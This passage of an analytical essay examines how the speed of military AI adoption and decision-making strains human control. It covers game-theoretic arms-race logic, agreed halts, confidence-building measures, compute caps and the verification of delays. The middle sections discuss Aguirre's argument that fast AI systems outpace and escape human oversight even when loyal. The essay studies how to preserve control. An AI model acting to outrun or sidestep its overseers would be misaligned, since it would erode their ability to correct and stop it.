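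Most of the strategy is about how quickly the military adopts AI, not how quickly AI acts in battle. Its goal is to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute, and officials must report monthly on how fast they are deploying systems. A military could do all of this and still require a person to approve every shot.

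The two kinds of speed are connected, though. One of the strategy's main projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hurried adoption can also leave less time to find faults, so a system makes more mistakes once it is running. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

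In terms of the game, the strategy asserts that g is greater than h, but it estimates neither. The claim is probably right for some uses, such as sorting maintenance records, where a late model is useless and errors do little harm. It is much harder to defend for systems that choose targets, because a single mistake may kill people or start a wider conflict.

The strategy also doesn't discuss how rivals might respond to it. If Chinese planners conclude that the United States will run fast whatever they do, they have no reason to hold back in the hope that it will too. Scharre had advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race partly because it might lead other countries to take shortcuts on testing.

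### Reasons to doubt the race

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense. By one common definition, rivals in an arms race increase their military spending by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. The Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is old, and spending is a poor measure of the danger that countries will race toward faster decisions. Removing a human check from a weapon costs almost nothing, so they could do this without any unusual rise in their budgets.

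A stronger objection is that war still depends on things that AI can't speed up much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers an attack on an enemy's mobile missile launchers. Even if the attacker found them all at once, it would still have to send their positions to its forces and launch a strike, and by then the launchers might have moved. Armies also have to move fuel and ammunition, which takes days.

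Physical delays don't always leave time for a human check. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 40 minutes, an AI system needs 5 minutes to find it, and a missile needs 25 to reach it. A 5-minute approval fits in the remaining 10 minutes, but with a 15-minute approval the missile arrives too late. If the enemy learns to move the launcher every 30 minutes, even a 5-minute approval is too long. The missile's slow flight makes the decision more urgent because it uses up most of the available time.

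Horowitz also argues that militaries want their systems to work. They test weapons strictly and are especially reluctant to give up control of the most destructive ones. In terms of the game, he is saying that h, the harm from a mistake, is large and that commanders know it. If h were 5 instead of 2, each side would run slowly without any agreement.

But commanders act on what they believe h to be. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until experience teaches them how well it works. An army that puts the harm from mistakes at 2 when it is really 5 will run its systems too fast. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust their system too much. Too little trust also does harm, because an army may reject a system that would have caught a false alarm.

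Countries also differ in how much they think they gain from speed. Horowitz argues that a country confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take risks with automation. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, as North Korea or Pakistan might, has more reason to take them. Dictators who distrust their own soldiers may also prefer machines that can't disobey. The most cautious military therefore can't hold the others to its own speed limit.

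### Agreed halts and human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals could agree in advance to halt automated operations for, say, an hour after certain events, much as stock markets halt trading. A halt applies to both sides, so in principle it preserves their relative positions. It is also easier to observe than a slower decision, since anyone can see whether drones have stopped flying. But the side that is winning when the halt begins has the most to lose from it, and may expect the other to use the hour to bring up reserves. A halt is more promising early in a crisis, when neither side is sure it wants a war. Even then, both would need a way to confirm that the triggering event was real, because a forged signal could shut down one side's defenses.

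The most prominent agreement so far covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use them. Both countries can easily keep this promise because they would gain little by breaking it. A country that can retaliate after an attack doesn't need to launch within seconds, and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. In the game, g is small and h is enormous, so each side would rather keep a person in charge whatever the other does.

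That also makes the agreement weak evidence that rivals can limit speed where being faster would give them an advantage. It has no inspections, and the countries most tempted to automate their nuclear forces didn't join it. It also doesn't slow conventional war. Horowitz warns that leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war might authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. A person would still make the decision, but under more pressure.

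How much that person helps depends on whether they have time and something to check. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, he also had independent information, from ground radars. They detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

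Faster AI could help someone in Petrov's position. If a program identified a launch two minutes sooner, leaders would have two more minutes to question the warning. Slowing that program to preserve human control would be self-defeating, because leaders would have less time to decide.

### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz also recommends confidence-building measures, which are less formal than treaties and are meant to prevent a war that neither side intends. About 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Horowitz suggests adding an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement for managing encounters between the two countries' ships. If a software fault sent a drone across a border, its owner could quickly explain to the other side what had happened.

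These measures leave each side's gain from speed unchanged, so they wouldn't stop a determined cheat. They help by preventing mistakes in the repeated game. If a rival misreads an accident as cheating, both sides may run fast from then on, even though both had meant to stay slow. If such an error happened in one round in 20, an agreement that ended at the first error would last 20 rounds on average. Halving the error rate would extend that to 40.

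The measures work best in peacetime, when countries have less reason to lie about an accident. Governments are also reluctant to share much because the measures may reveal something about military capabilities. As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each AI laboratory publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long it takes to check them. This would reveal little to competitors and wouldn't require anyone to slow down. A similar figure for weapons, such as the shortest time operators have to stop a shot, would be more sensitive because an enemy could plan around it.

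### The slow chief executive

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, argues that a slow overseer eventually loses control of a fast system even if the system is loyal. His example is a chief executive whose staff all work at 100 times the executive's speed. In *Control Inversion* (2025), a later version of the argument, the company runs 50 times as fast as the executive, so a ten-minute meeting lasts more than eight hours for the staff, and the executive's week-long holiday lasts almost a year.

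Aguirre's argument has two steps. First, the staff give good advice and the executive is always behind, so approving their suggestions becomes a habit. Competition strengthens the habit, because a company that waits for its executive to think loses to one that doesn't. Second, the executive no longer understands the company's activities well enough to direct them. Aguirre cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that, roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways to behave. A person has far too few to control a system that is faster and more complex in every respect.

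The argument is convincing that nobody could review each action of such a system, but less convincing that all control must fail. Executives could never follow all of their companies' daily work, yet they run them by setting rules, hiring auditors and keeping a few large decisions for themselves. An AI system could also have fast automated auditors, though people would have to trust them. Slowing the system would also help with only part of the problem. The later paper defines meaningful control to include understanding a system, changing its goals, overriding it and shutting it down. Extra time makes it easier to override or stop a system, but a person may never understand it, however slowly it runs.

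*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system has to wait for physical experiments and for people to authorize certain steps, so the main danger is how much critical infrastructure it controls. It recommends requiring physical keys and approval from several people before such a system can use anything that could do great harm. The paper acknowledges that this protection is missing where everything is digital, as in machine-speed financial transfers.

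It also observes that required approvals slow the most efficient systems the most. A ten-hour approval lengthens a 1,000-hour project by 1 percent, but if a better system does the same work in ten hours, the approval doubles the total time. This is reassuring as long as the approval stays in place, but it also means that the faster AI becomes, the more a company or army can gain by dropping the approval before its rivals do.

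### A limit on how fast large networks run

Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing speed of any one neural network at 10 petaFLOP/s, or 10 million billion arithmetic operations per second. This is about 30 times the speed of a high-end consumer graphics card. Small specialized programs could still react very quickly, but he expects the cap to keep the most powerful general systems from working much faster than people.

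The chips would enforce the cap. A cluster able to exceed it would need regular permission from a remote custodian, who would license each further block of computation and receive data about the cluster's use. The United States would set up this system first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips, under a new United Nations agency. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them.

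Of the remedies here, a cap enforced by the chips themselves comes closest to creating the shared authority that the game needs. A company that knows its rivals' chips will stop at the same limit loses little by accepting it. But the United States and China, themselves rivals in the game, would have to create that authority together, and either might exempt its own military. The cap would also do little to stop attackers who use small models, or to slow weapons like the Phalanx gun, which need very little computing power to react faster than a person.

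The cap may also be too loose to keep people in the loop. By a common rule of thumb, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with a trillion parameters could generate around 5,000 tokens a second under the cap. A person would need more than ten minutes to read that many. Aguirre mentions a stricter alternative, a minimum time between successive computations in a large system, which would be closer to throttling in the ordinary sense.

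Technical progress would also erode the cap. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, a system that needs ten times the permitted speed today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. Consumer graphics cards might reach the limit within a decade or so, and inspectors would then have to watch millions of ordinary computers. The agency could lower the cap, but each reduction would affect more people and give them more reason to resist.

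### How anyone could verify a delay

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, and a country that destroys its missiles needs a long time to build more. A software delay, by contrast, may be a single line of code that its owner can show inspectors and delete after they leave. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

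Timing a system from outside can show that a side has broken a speed limit, but it can't prove that a side is following one. If both sides have promised to wait ten seconds before firing, a side that fires after two has broken the promise, but one that fires after twelve may be keeping it or may be hiding a faster mode for a real war. Tamper-proof records of each decision would be better evidence about the system that keeps them, but they wouldn't cover a second system in another building.

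Chips are easier to track than code because they are physical and come from few suppliers. But a chip's records can show how much computation it did without showing whether a person approved the output.

Inspectors can check a delay most easily when it is a physical object, such as the coil of cable at the IEX exchange. But cable is impractical for delays long enough for people to act. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers through fiber in a second, so a one-second delay would take enough cable to circle the Earth five times. A lock that needs two people to turn keys is more practical. Inspectors can see it, and removing it from hundreds of launchers takes work that satellites or visitors might notice. These locks suit long-range missiles, which can usually wait for someone to turn a key. A gun defending a ship from a missile two seconds away can't wait, so its owners have to rely on the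 conditions they set before switching it on.
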